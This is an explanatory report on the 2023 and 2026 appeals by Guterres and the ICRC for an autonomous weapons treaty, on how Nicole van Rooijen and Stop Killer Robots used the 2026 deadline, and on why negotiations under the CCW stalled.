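# Nicole van Rooijen and the Guterres and Red Cross call for an autonomous weapons treaty by 2026

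## What Guterres and the Red Cross asked for in 2023 and again in 2026

Autonomous weapon systems, which campaigners call killer robots, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. On 5 October 2023, António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), asked governments to negotiate a treaty on these weapons and conclude it by 2026. Nicole van Rooijen, who has pressed governments to do so, is executive director of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of about 270 civil society organisations (UN News, 2025). Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal in August 2026. Three months later, a conference in Geneva failed to agree on a mandate to start negotiating (ICRC, 2026), and no treaty exists.

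### The weapons and the convention

The definition covers more old weapons than the nickname suggests. After a person switches on or launches the system, its sensors compare the surroundings with a "target profile", a set of technical indicators that stand in for a target, and a match triggers the strike. The user therefore does not choose the particular target or know exactly when and where the weapon will hit, as the ICRC (2021) explained in a background paper to its position. The paper's examples of systems already in service included guns and missiles that defend warships against incoming fire, similar defences on tanks, and loitering munitions that home in on radars. Armed forces mostly used them for short periods, away from civilians and with an operator who could step in. The ICRC knew of none in use against people except landmines. It worried that many remote-controlled weapons could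 already find and track targets, and would need only a software upgrade or a change of doctrine to fire on their own.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that opened for signature in 1981. The CCW is a framework treaty whose general rules forbid indiscriminate attacks and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Separate protocols cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Rules on autonomous weapons could be added as another protocol.

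The difficulty is that the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in March 2026 (*Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). This allows a single country to block a proposal, as Human Rights Watch (2021) pointed out. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (Stop Killer Robots, 2026) describes a way around this in Article 8 of the convention. A state proposes a protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General asks all parties for their views. If a majority (65 or more) agree, he convenes a negotiating conference open to every state.

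The talks began in 2014 as informal meetings of experts. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019, including that existing law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for their use. In *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) draw partly on confidential interviews with diplomats to explain what went wrong after that. States could not agree on whether they wanted a treaty, a political declaration or a clarification of existing law, or on what an autonomous weapon was. Trust between them had declined. In the early years, many also treated autonomous weapons as a future issue, and there was little public outrage to push them to act quickly.

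The CCW works by consensus, and at its Review Conference in December 2021 a few countries prevented progress. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails but hope emerges* blamed a minority that included the United States and Russia. Human Rights Watch (2022) concluded that the forum was "incapable of producing a credible outcome" and urged states to negotiate elsewhere, by majority vote. In May 2023, after nearly ten years of discussion, the GGE had got no further than a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limitations, according to *Autonomous weapons*, the ICRC's statement after that month's session.

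### Where the date and the substance came from

The 2026 deadline dates from July 2023, when Guterres recommended in *A New Agenda for Peace*, a United Nations policy brief on preventing war, that states "conclude, by 2026" a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or a protocol to one. He wanted it to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that operate with no person controlling or overseeing them and that armed forces cannot use without breaking international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), and to regulate all the others. Read literally, this wording would ban only weapons that meet both conditions.

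Guterres gave no reason in that passage for choosing 2026. In November 2023, the CCW's parties set a similar deadline, giving the GGE until the end of 2026 to finish its work. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the July recommendation. The day after the joint appeal, Human Rights Watch called the timeframe bold.

The UN set the date, but most of the substance came from the Red Cross. The ICRC had urged states since 2015 to agree on limits, without saying whether these had to be law. On 12 May 2021 it recommended new binding rules. These would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, ban those designed or used to apply force against persons, and regulate all others. Diplomats call this combination of bans and regulation the two-tier approach.

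### The joint appeal, request by request

In the *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, published by the ICRC in October 2023, Guterres and Spoljaric asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict. The ICRC had proposed the same ban in more detail in 2021. It argued that if the people in charge cannot anticipate what will set off a strike, they cannot limit its effects as the law requires, or explain afterwards why the weapon hit one person and not another. The law already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so part of this request restates an existing rule, but an explicit ban would clarify which autonomous weapons the rule covers.

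The joint appeal is more emphatic than the ICRC's position on machines that target people, but less exact. Guterres and Spoljaric called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross", and added that international law should prohibit "machines with the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement". The second phrase comes almost word for word from *A New Agenda for Peace*, where Guterres had also called such machines morally repugnant and politically unacceptable. Its scope is unclear. Under the ICRC's wording, a munition that looks for tanks targets an object, so it would face limits, not a ban. But if it triggers itself and kills the crew, it has arguably taken lives without human involvement, though a person launched it, which is involvement of a kind. A negotiator could read the phrase as covering most autonomous weapons or almost none.

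For all other systems, Guterres and Spoljaric wanted restrictions on where, when and for how long armed forces use them, on the types of target and on the scale of force. They also wanted effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time. The joint appeal's list closely follows the ICRC's 2021 list but is less detailed. It omits the ICRC's suggestions to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, military radars or warships, and to limit use to places without civilians.

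The closing request was procedural: world leaders should launch negotiations on a legally binding instrument and conclude them by 2026.

### The case for new law

Guterres and Spoljaric argued that autonomous weapons could make war easier to start. A government that believes its own soldiers and civilians face less risk may enter a conflict it would otherwise have avoided, or unintentionally escalate one. They wrote that robotics and artificial intelligence were becoming easier to obtain, and that the scientists and industry leaders behind the advances were warning about the dangers. They presented a treaty as a preventive measure, and thought a decade of UN discussion had laid the foundation for it.

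They argue that international humanitarian law bans certain weapons and generally restricts the use of all others, and that states remain accountable for violations. Without a specific agreement, though, states can hold different views about how the general rules apply to a weapon that chooses its own target. A later position paper, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, confirms that states disagree about what limits on design and use follow from the existing rules.

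The ICRC explained this in more detail in its 2021 background paper. Soldiers may not attack someone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, or a civilian who is taking no direct part in the fighting. Whether a person is protected in this way depends on their conduct and intent, which a target profile captures badly, and can change in the minutes between launch and strike. For these reasons, the ICRC found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

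The ICRC acknowledged that some states consider national measures sufficient without a treaty. It also listed the military attractions of autonomous weapons: faster reactions, swarms that need few operators, and attacks that continue when an enemy jams the radio link. Some proponents argue that such weapons would obey the law better than humans do. The ICRC replied that the comparison should be between people who use ordinary weapons on targets they choose and people who use autonomous weapons on targets they do not choose, rather than between humans and machines. The second group knows less about what it is about to hit. This is a fair point about how the weapons work, but it rests on reasoning about the process rather than measured error rates, so it does not settle the question for a defence ministry that expects machines to make fewer mistakes.

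### Did they ask for a total ban?

Guterres and the Red Cross asked for limits on "all other types of autonomous weapons", which makes sense only if some remain legal, so they were not asking for a total ban. UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* reported this correctly on the day. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy paper of June 2026, states that "The aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons".

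Some coverage has still presented the appeal as a call for a total ban. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) described the 2023 text as a call for states to ban autonomous weapon systems by 2026. Global Issues' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025), a repost of a UN News story, had a headline about a "global ban", though the article correctly mentioned regulations as well as prohibitions.

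Guterres is partly responsible for the confusion. In the message behind that story, which the UN published as *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*, he called for a ban on machines that can take human lives without human control. A listener who takes "killer robot" to mean any autonomous weapon will think he wants to abolish them all. He never meant to include systems that shoot down incoming mortar rounds, though they also fit the definition of an autonomous weapon.

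### "Software which writes itself"

Guterres and Spoljaric gave weapons controlled by machine learning algorithms as an example of unpredictable weapons, and described the algorithms as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". This is a loose description of machine learning. People write the training program, choose the data and set the objective. The program then adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit the data. The phrase is accurate to the extent that nobody writes the finished decision rules by hand. But the software does not ordinarily rewrite its own code, and engineers can freeze the parameters before a weapon enters service.

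The ICRC's 2021 paper more carefully separates two problems that the slogan treats as one. The first is opacity, meaning that even the people who built a model may be unable to explain or predict how it will respond. The second is that a system may keep learning in the field, so that its targeting parameters drift after lawyers have reviewed it. Only the second resembles software that writes itself. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) more aptly called image recognition and similar systems "brittle", meaning that they can fail unpredictably in real-world conditions and that an opponent can fool them.

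This affects which weapons the treaty would ban. The example implies that every weapon controlled by machine learning is unacceptable, which would rule out a frozen, well-tested model that recognises radar sets at sea. But under the wording of the request itself, the test is whether people can predict the weapon's effects, and that model might pass, depending on where and for how long someone uses it.

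### The renewed appeal of August 2026

The ICRC published the second appeal on 25 August 2026, less than three months before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. It differs from the first on nearly every operative point.

| | Joint appeal, October 2023 | Renewed appeal, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems to prohibit | Those with unpredictable effects; machines that take lives without human involvement | "Clear prohibitions", with no list |
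| Limits on other systems | Place, time, duration, targets, scale of force, supervision | "Restrictions", with no list |
| Machine learning | The example of an unacceptable system | No mention |
| Machines that target people | A moral line not to cross | A red line now "dangerously close" |
| Forum | No choice between UN bodies | The CCW Review Conference of November 2026 |
| Start of negotiations | No separate date | "Now" |
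| End of negotiations | By 2026 | No date |

Guterres and Spoljaric strengthened their warnings, writing that the gap between technology and regulation had widened since 2023. They warned that if states failed to act, future generations would inherit a world in which responsibility for errors is harder to establish. UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls*, a report on that day's press briefing, mentioned unconfirmed reports of fully autonomous drones in combat. The ICRC's Laurent Gisel told the briefing that weapons of this kind already exist, and that he was concerned about the move towards artificial intelligence that operators find harder to understand.

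The requests became less specific. One likely reason is that by 2026 the GGE had a detailed draft of its own, and Guterres and Spoljaric wanted states to negotiate from that work, which they called "the ideal basis". Naming particular bans might have reopened arguments the experts had spent three years on. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said the renewed appeal called for two specific prohibitions, on unpredictable and on anti-personnel weapons. The ICRC recommends both, but the August text lists neither. The Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) was more accurate in noting that the appeal did not call for a blanket ban.

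In August 2026, Guterres and the Red Cross also dropped their 2023 deadline of finishing a treaty by 2026. They wrote instead, "Negotiations must begin now", and called the Review Conference "the clearest path available" for states to decide to negotiate. With four months of the year left and no mandate, states could not have finished a treaty in time. Even Stop Killer Robots, which wanted speed, proposed a year for the negotiations alone. UN Geneva nevertheless described the August text as renewing a "deadline-driven push". When the conference opened on 16 November, Guterres again urged delegates to move towards negotiating, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026).

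### Launching and concluding

States need a mandate to launch negotiations, which authorises delegates to bargain over the text of a treaty instead of just discussing the subject. Negotiations conclude when states agree on the finished text, but the treaty takes legal force later. The CCW, for example, opened for signature in April 1981 and took effect in December 1983.

The 2023 appeal set 2026 as the deadline for finishing negotiations. Guterres and Spoljaric called on leaders to launch negotiations "and to conclude such negotiations by 2026". Human Rights Watch immediately described this as a timeframe for completing the talks. Guterres repeated the deadline in a report to the General Assembly in 2024 and again in May 2025, when he asked for the "conclusion" of an instrument by 2026.

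Other accounts were less clear about the 2026 deadline. The headline of *United Nations Secretary-General and the President of the International Committee* (2023), from the UN's own disarmament office (UNODA), included the two leaders' call for negotiations to start "as soon as possible" but not the date for finishing them. In 2026, JURIST described the 2023 appeal only as a call to launch negotiations.

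Guterres and Spoljaric asked states to finish the treaty by 2026, but a reader who knows only that year and these versions of the appeal could easily take 2026 as the deadline for starting talks. A mandate from the Review Conference that November would have met that much easier deadline. But the coalition estimated that negotiations would take one year, so states would have finished the treaty around November 2027, too late to meet the actual deadline.

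## How van Rooijen and Stop Killer Robots used the deadline

Stop Killer Robots at first treated 2026 as the deadline for finishing a treaty, as Guterres had intended. By August 2026, the coalition was asking governments to start negotiations by the end of the year and no longer mentioned a date for finishing them. Van Rooijen took over during this change. She endorsed the original deadline in a May 2025 speech, but more often complained that negotiations had not begun.

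### The coalition and its new director

The coalition's member organisations work in more than 70 countries. They want a treaty that guarantees "meaningful human control", their term for how much human judgment and control the law should require over the use of force.

Van Rooijen came from the ICRC, where she worked on protecting civilians in armed conflict. ICCR's *Nicole van Rooijen*, a biography from a network of faith-based investors, lists postings in Côte d'Ivoire, Colombia, Zimbabwe, Afghanistan, Gaza and Jordan before she moved to Geneva. Stop Killer Robots' *Introducing our new Executive Director* says she spent over a decade at the ICRC, most recently as head of protection for Asia and the Pacific. In the campaign's *Real Stories*, van Rooijen said she had been there for over 15 years. She became executive director of Stop Killer Robots in January 2025, so she was still on the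 ICRC's staff when its president issued the joint appeal. Neither biography says she helped write it.

When van Rooijen joined the coalition, she said her field experience had taught her the human cost of war and the need for new law to keep pace with military technology. When the coalition asked her in *Real Stories* what should be done about killer robots, she said states needed "to start negotiations as soon as possible", but gave no date.

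The coalition also reorganised during her first year. Mines Action Canada had previously handled its money and staff. In 2025 the coalition became an active Swiss association and began moving to an independent secretariat in Geneva, where the CCW meets. In her message for Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, van Rooijen said the coalition had also widened its work to include AI systems that suggest targets to human operators. A treaty on autonomous weapons remained the main objective, and she hoped the other work would put pressure on the UN talks. That year 41 parliamentarians from eight countries signed the coalition's pledge. The coalition and the investment firm Etica Funds also launched a statement that investors could use to back a treaty.

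### The deadline before van Rooijen

The 2026 deadline seems to have been Guterres's idea rather than the coalition's. While his office was preparing *A New Agenda for Peace*, the coalition asked him to stress the urgent need for a treaty, but the passage it later quoted from its submission contains no deadline. In Stop Killer Robots' July 2023 response, *UN Secretary-General calls for new international law*, Isabelle Jones called the timeline "unprecedented" and hoped it would help states to "move beyond procedural deadlock".

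The coalition responded to the joint appeal on 5 October 2023, the day it came out. Stop Killer Robots (2023) noted that Guterres and Spoljaric wanted states to conclude negotiations by 2026. It said most of the states in the discussions supported new rules, and it blamed a small number for blocking progress. It suggested that states vote for a resolution on autonomous weapons at the coming session of the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a decision. Van Rooijen had no role in this response because she was still at the ICRC.

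The Assembly adopted the resolution, its first on the subject, but nobody had yet authorised negotiations. States only called on the international community to address the weapons' risks, according to Common Dreams' *Experts Warn Window for International Regulation on Killer Robots Is 'Rapidly Shrinking'*.

The coalition tried again in August 2024 with a more specific request. Stop Killer Robots (2024) told the GGE that Guterres had called on states to negotiate new law by 2026 and that "we must heed this". It urged them to pass a General Assembly resolution that year mandating negotiations, in a forum that was open to every state and where a small minority could not block progress. Talks could then have started in early 2025, nearly two years before the deadline.

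The coalition added that it would be "utterly unacceptable" to return to the CCW in later years, amid reports of harm from autonomous weapons, if negotiations had still not begun. After the session, Stop Killer Robots (2024) complained that there was "little to show for it" and noted that the GGE did not have to report until the 2026 Review Conference. If states waited for the experts to finish before negotiating, they would have almost no time left to meet Guterres's deadline for the treaty.

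In December 2024 the General Assembly mandated informal consultations in New York, which fell well short of what the coalition had asked for.

### Van Rooijen's speech and interviews in 2025

Van Rooijen spoke on the first day of the consultations, which took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. The organisers had asked her to present to the delegates the views of the ICRC, regional bodies, campaigners, scientists and companies, whose 29 submissions were in an annex to Guterres's 2024 report on autonomous weapons. Most of her speech, *Summary of ANNEX II of the UN SG’s report* (Van Rooijen, 2025), therefore summarises other people's views.

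Common Dreams quoted van Rooijen as saying that "the time has come to negotiate and adopt a treaty". In the speech, this sentence belongs to a list of principles that she described as common to the different groups. She clearly agreed with it herself, but she probably overstated how far the groups agreed. Earlier in the speech she had said that views in industry varied, and that a number of industry representatives supported clearer international standards, which a company can support without wanting a treaty.

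Near the end, van Rooijen said that Guterres had "rightly called for the conclusion" of a legally binding instrument by 2026, which is her clearest public endorsement of the date. In a separate statement from the floor that day, Stop Killer Robots (2025) called the meeting "a turning point in global diplomacy" and asked for everyone to be included.

Van Rooijen was more critical of the process in UN News' *‘Political courage’ urgently needed to address ‘killer robots’* (2025), an audio interview published on 14 May. UN News also published a written story with her comments. She saw a "huge improvement" in agreement on the substance, particularly on the two-tier approach, but states still had not settled what exactly makes a weapon autonomous or how to write meaningful human control into law. She mainly objected that the talks were only consultations. "We are not yet negotiating," she said,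 calling this a problem, and she demanded that states start. UN News blurred this distinction by referring to continuing negotiations in its introduction to the audio.

Stop Killer Robots' account of the meeting, *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need*, reported that Guterres and Spoljaric had repeated their call to conclude a treaty by 2026. In the same account, the coalition asked states to prepare a General Assembly resolution with "the goal of negotiating a new international treaty" in 2026. Negotiating in 2026 is a more modest aim than concluding by 2026, but the two were compatible because a resolution in late 2025 would have left a full year for the talks.

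In June, van Rooijen gave an interview to CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups. The interview's title, *‘Enabling machines to make life and death decisions is morally unjustifiable’*, states her moral objection to the weapons. CIVICUS writes in its introduction that Guterres had set a 2026 deadline for a binding treaty, but that description of the date is not van Rooijen's.

### From finishing to starting

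On 17 October 2025, Yanitra Kumaraguru spoke for the coalition in the First Committee, the part of the General Assembly that deals with disarmament. She told states to heed the repeated calls by Guterres and Spoljaric "to negotiate a legally binding instrument" by 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The two leaders had asked states to conclude the instrument by then, but her wording could also mean that states should only be negotiating by that date. She was clear that states also had to "urgently begin negotiations".

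The General Assembly passed its next resolution in December. According to the Stop Killer Robots annual report, the resolution called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It did not set the goal for 2026 that the coalition had wanted in May.

In August 2026 the coalition estimated that negotiations would take a year. By that estimate, the deadline of the end of 2026 probably became impossible to meet in December 2025. States would have had to start negotiating by the end of that month, and the December resolution was the last obvious opportunity to arrange that, because the Review Conference was still eleven months away.

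Van Rooijen did not mention the deadline in her message in the annual report. She wanted states to "act with courage and determination" at the Review Conference in November 2026. She also wrote that a majority of states had said they were ready to negotiate a treaty based on the rolling text, the GGE chair's draft of possible elements. This was an overstatement, since the same report counted only 46 such states at the end of 2025.

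In the first months of 2026, van Rooijen's colleagues focused on whether the rules would be legally binding. Elizabeth Minor, the coalition's head of policy, attended a summit in Spain on responsible military AI in February. A Stop Killer Robots (2026) press release quoted her as saying that the unenforceable guidelines likely to come out of it "aren't enough". In March, Lauren Barnard told the GGE that states should negotiate the rolling text into a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) records that she asked them to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the opening of one section, because the phrase implied that the measures below it were additional to the law, and the coalition wanted them to become law.

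When Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal that August, the coalition announced it the same day under the headline "A Moral Red Line". The Irish Times reported in *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) that the two leaders now wanted negotiations to begin at once, a point the coalition had been stressing for over a year. Van Rooijen does not appear to have commented publicly on the renewed appeal, or on the disappearance of the deadline she had endorsed.

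### The briefing of August 2026

The coalition set out its position most fully that month in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, an advocacy briefing for governments. The briefing lists Minor as the contact and does not mention van Rooijen, so it is evidence of the coalition's policy but not of her reasoning.

Stop Killer Robots gave diplomats a task for each remaining meeting of 2026. At the GGE's last session, which ended on 4 September, they were to stop anyone from cutting or weakening the text. At the First Committee in October and November, they were to declare that they intended to negotiate urgently. At the Review Conference, they were to agree on a mandate for a new CCW protocol or, if consensus proved impossible, propose one under Article 8.

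The coalition would not accept another round of discussions. It wanted a mandate with a time limit, and thought one year was enough "given the progress made". By progress it mainly meant the rolling text, which gave negotiators a starting point. It did not offer a timetable for the year or compare it with how long other treaties had taken.

Talks on this schedule would have run past the 2026 deadline, but the coalition did not discuss this, and the briefing does not mention the joint appeal or its date. Van Rooijen took a similar line when the Review Conference opened on 16 November. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that she called for time-limited negotiations on a binding treaty. She described the moment as "a critical juncture", a phrase she had also used in New York eighteen months earlier.

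The coalition had become more flexible about where to negotiate. In 2024 it had insisted on a forum that a minority could not block. Two years later it considered the forum less important than starting negotiations, and its first choice was a protocol to the CCW. This was a concession because, under the CCW's usual practice, negotiators would face the consensus rule again when they tried to adopt the text. As a safeguard, the coalition said that if some states refused to take part, those that "still value international law" should go ahead without them.

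Stop Killer Robots made no concessions on anti-personnel systems, which are autonomous weapons that target people, and wanted negotiators to add a ban on them. The coalition raised the issue with the GGE in 2024 and 2025, and in August 2026 it complained that states had still not addressed it. It also worried that discussions had come to focus on compliance with international law at the expense of the broader principle of meaningful human control.

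In her New York speech, van Rooijen had presented civil society groups' reasons for such a ban. They object that a machine cannot recognise the value of a human life, and that an autonomous weapon reduces people to data points for an algorithm to process, which they call "digital dehumanisation". This goes further than the ICRC's worry that sensors cannot reliably tell who is surrendering or wounded, because better sensors might one day resolve that worry but not the objection about human dignity. Amnesty International, a coalition member, also argued that because police use weapons almost entirely against people, a ban on anti-personnel systems would in effect keep autonomous weapons out of policing as well.

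A sceptic could reply that a gunner shelling a position from many kilometres away does not recognise the value of the lives there either. The campaigners would have to answer that a person still made the decision and can be held to account for it. Van Rooijen's summary includes this argument: operators who cannot fully understand what a weapon is likely to do can neither prevent an unlawful attack nor be held to account for failing to prevent it.

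The demand for a ban is in tension with the one-year estimate, which depends on the progress states had already made on the text. That text lacked one of the coalition's central prohibitions. Negotiators would have had to add it and settle the definitions within that year.

### Why hurry, and why set a date?

Van Rooijen has argued for speed more than for any particular year. "The cost of our inaction will be greater the longer we wait," she told UN News, because, she said, the systems were becoming cheaper to develop and so easier for both states and armed groups to get. In the annual report she added that the lack of rules had let states and companies develop, test and deploy the technology with minimal constraint.

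The strongest part of the argument is that delay makes later negotiations harder. Each year without a treaty, more armed forces buy these weapons, train with them and plan around them, so their governments have more to lose from a ban. If rules came early, most states would be giving up weapons they do not yet have. The argument is weaker for armed groups, which do not sign treaties. A treaty could affect them only indirectly, for example by restricting what states produce and sell.

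Van Rooijen does not seem to have explained in public why a fixed date would help. Jones came closest in 2023, when she hoped that Guterres's call would get states past their procedural deadlock. When decisions need consensus, opponents can stall a treaty if they keep asking for more discussion, and each session looks like progress. A deadline presumably helps by making the delay visible and giving supporters a reason to take the issue to another forum. Supporters faced this kind of delay in November 2026, when the parties agreed to keep talking until 2028, as *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported. Nobody could enforce Guterres's deadline, and states that opposed a treaty faced no obvious consequences for letting it pass.

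In its August briefing, the coalition argued that states should reach further agreement by negotiating, in response to the usual objection that they still disagree on basic matters, including what an autonomous weapon is. This is reasonable up to a point, because a government can defend its preferred definition for years in a discussion without conceding anything, but in a negotiation it may have to give up part of it to get something else it wants. Van Rooijen's account from May 2025 also supports the coalition's argument, because if states already accept the two-tier approach, they can bargain over which weapons belong in each tier.

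However, this works only with governments that want a treaty. A government that prefers no treaty gains nothing from a compromise, and under the consensus rule it can block both the mandate and the final text.

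## Whether a treaty by 2026 was achievable

States could have finished a treaty by the end of 2026 only if they had moved the talks outside the CCW and started negotiating by about the end of 2025. The deadline could not be met within the CCW after November 2023, when the parties agreed on a slower timetable six weeks after the joint appeal. Before the conference of November 2026, most of the disagreement was about whether states would or should move the talks.

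### What people expected

Human Rights Watch thought states could meet the deadline. In August 2024, its report *Killer Robots* urged them to open negotiations in a new forum and suggested the General Assembly. It had some grounds for optimism, since more than 73 countries had contributed to Guterres's report on autonomous weapons that summer, and 47 of the 58 submissions favoured some kind of prohibition or regulation. In April, 144 countries had attended a conference on the subject in Vienna. Human Rights Watch also expected the Assembly to deal with matters that the CCW talks had neglected, such as human rights law and the spread of the weapons.

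Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE, told Reuters in March 2026 that states would realistically miss the 2026 deadline, as Le Poidevin reported. He pointed out that the deadline was outside the remit of his talks and that states were struggling to reach consensus even on non-binding elements. He wanted regulation and warned that technology would overtake states if they waited.

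Others doubted that states would agree to start negotiating. A paper from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, predicted that the CCW would never agree on a negotiating mandate because certain states kept blocking one. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, was slightly less definite. It predicted no CCW negotiations before 2027 and called a veto by Russia, the United States or others "possible (bordering on likely)". The outcome of the conference fit both forecasts. It ended with an agreement to hold more talks, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

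In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, rejected the choice between a treaty and nothing. He based the argument on his study with Goussac. He wrote that governments privately weigh how restrictive the rules should be, whether to cover human rights and security as well as humanitarian harm, and whether to seek everything at once or in stages, but that the public debate is reduced to "ban or bust". He thought a political declaration, or agreed guidance on existing law, could still influence how states behave and help them work towards a treaty. He admitted that a franker debate might show that states disagree more than they had thought.

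Some evidence supports his view. In September 2026 the GGE adopted a weakened final text by consensus, so a modest non-binding result was possible in a year when a treaty was not. The usual objection, made in Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), is that non-binding documents would legitimise any autonomous weapon whose users followed them.

### The case against any new treaty

Russia and the United States, among others, oppose a new binding instrument because they consider existing law sufficient. At the GGE's July 2022 session, Russia, India and the United States also said that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties while humans remained in control. Russia added that machines cannot "panic", and Cuba replied that the human tendency to panic may be a good thing. Human Rights Watch, which reported these remarks, disagreed with the objectors, but their argument deserves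 an answer because a broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths if machines make fewer deadly mistakes than frightened soldiers.

The objectors wanted different things. In 2022 the United States and five other states proposed a set of "principles and best practices", and the United Kingdom proposed a manual on how existing law applies. Russia opposed any new rules. It also opposed moving the subject out of the CCW, where it can block a decision on its own. Its delegate, explaining Russia's vote on the first General Assembly resolution, said the text was an attempt to undermine what states had created under the CCW, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023).

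Supporters of a treaty answer that nobody may be clearly accountable when a machine chooses the target, though objectors can reply that someone still launched the weapon. The objectors' claim that existing law suffices is the weaker part of their case, because states disagree about what that law requires of these weapons. But the objectors could block a mandate whether or not they were right, so the merits of the arguments hardly affected whether the deadline could be met.

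### A mandate for something smaller

On 17 November 2023, the CCW's parties told the GGE to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations 2025). Elements are the parts of an agreement, such as a definition and a list of prohibitions. The words "without prejudging its nature" left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, a declaration or a set of guidelines, so states that opposed a treaty could take part without conceding anything. Human Rights Watch pointed out in *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024) that the mandate did not authorise anyone to negotiate a protocol.

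In den Bosch kept strictly to these terms. When he opened the GGE's last session on 31 August 2026, he described the task as formulating the elements, "Nothing less, but also nothing more" (United Nations (2026)).

This plan made the 2026 deadline impossible to meet. Even if every state had agreed at the Review Conference in November 2026 to negotiate a treaty, they would have had about six weeks to write it.

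The parties could have changed course at their annual meeting. But in November 2025 they struggled to find a country willing to chair it, and they cut a three-day agenda to half an hour of administrative decisions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025). The coalition saw this as part of a deliberate effort to undermine the convention.

Lack of meeting time was probably not the main problem. The GGE had up to 20 days across 2024 and 2025 and another ten in 2026. States were able to negotiate the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons in about four weeks of formal sessions because they had a mandate to write a treaty and could outvote anyone who objected.

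### How fast states have moved elsewhere

That treaty is one of three precedents that Human Rights Watch used in 2022 to argue for leaving the CCW. In each case, states had grown frustrated with a forum that worked by consensus. Canada launched the landmine talks after a CCW conference produced only a weak protocol. Norway announced the cluster munitions process on the last day of another CCW conference, which had refused to negotiate. A General Assembly resolution led to the nuclear ban.

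| Treaty | Start of the process | Adoption | Time taken | Latest start to finish by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty | October 1996 | September 1997 | Just under 12 months | Mid-January 2026 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | February 2007 | May 2008 | 15 months | End of September 2025 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Late 2016 | July 2017 | About 7 months | End of May 2026 |

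By this measure Human Rights Watch was right in August 2024, because states had 28 months left, nearly twice as long as the slowest of the three treaties took.

Human Rights Watch attributed the speed to a shared purpose, clear deadlines, wide participation and the option of voting. Only governments that endorsed the goal of a landmine ban could take a full part in the final talks on that treaty, while others could only observe. Negotiators could adopt text by a two-thirds majority. The landmine and cluster munitions talks never needed a vote, but the nuclear talks did, and one state voted against the treaty and one abstained. Under a consensus rule, the single objection would have blocked it.

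These three treaties are successes chosen by an advocate, and they probably make a treaty on autonomous weapons look easier to achieve than it is. A landmine is a recognisable object, and the treaty bans it outright. A two-tier treaty on autonomous weapons would have to define a way of using force that many different weapons can share, ban part of it and set workable rules for the rest. The 15 months it took to agree the cluster munitions treaty seem a better guide than the seven for the nuclear weapons treaty. On that estimate, states had to start by September 2025 to finish by the end of 2026.

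### Why supporters stayed in the CCW

Supporters of a treaty largely chose to stay with the CCW. A small group of mostly Western states regarded it as the only acceptable forum. Diplomats told Blanchard and Goussac that supporters seemed to be deliberately keeping the General Assembly's work modest and complementary to the GGE's so that this group would stay on board. Some governments also told Human Rights Watch privately in 2022 that starting a rival process would look like bad faith after years of calling for progress in Geneva.

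Even Austria, which led the General Assembly resolutions, looked to the CCW for the decision. Its ambassador, Alexander Kmentt, had helped bring about the nuclear ban treaty, so he knew how to work around a blocked forum. Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, told Asian and Pacific officials in April that one forum could not cover the whole subject. He wanted the Assembly to discuss human rights, proliferation and the risk of escalation, and to give countries outside the CCW a say. But he described the GGE as "close to the finishing line" and hoped the Review Conference would agree on the next step.

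Human Rights Watch, which had written in 2022 that the CCW had run its course, moved in the same direction. In January 2026, its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* praised the rolling text as a good basis for negotiations, and by September it was asking the Review Conference for a mandate.

The strategy was reasonable if the reluctant states could be persuaded, and the number of supporters rose sharply in 2026. But pursuing it took up the months in which states could have negotiated a treaty elsewhere.

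### Are rules worth having without the major powers?

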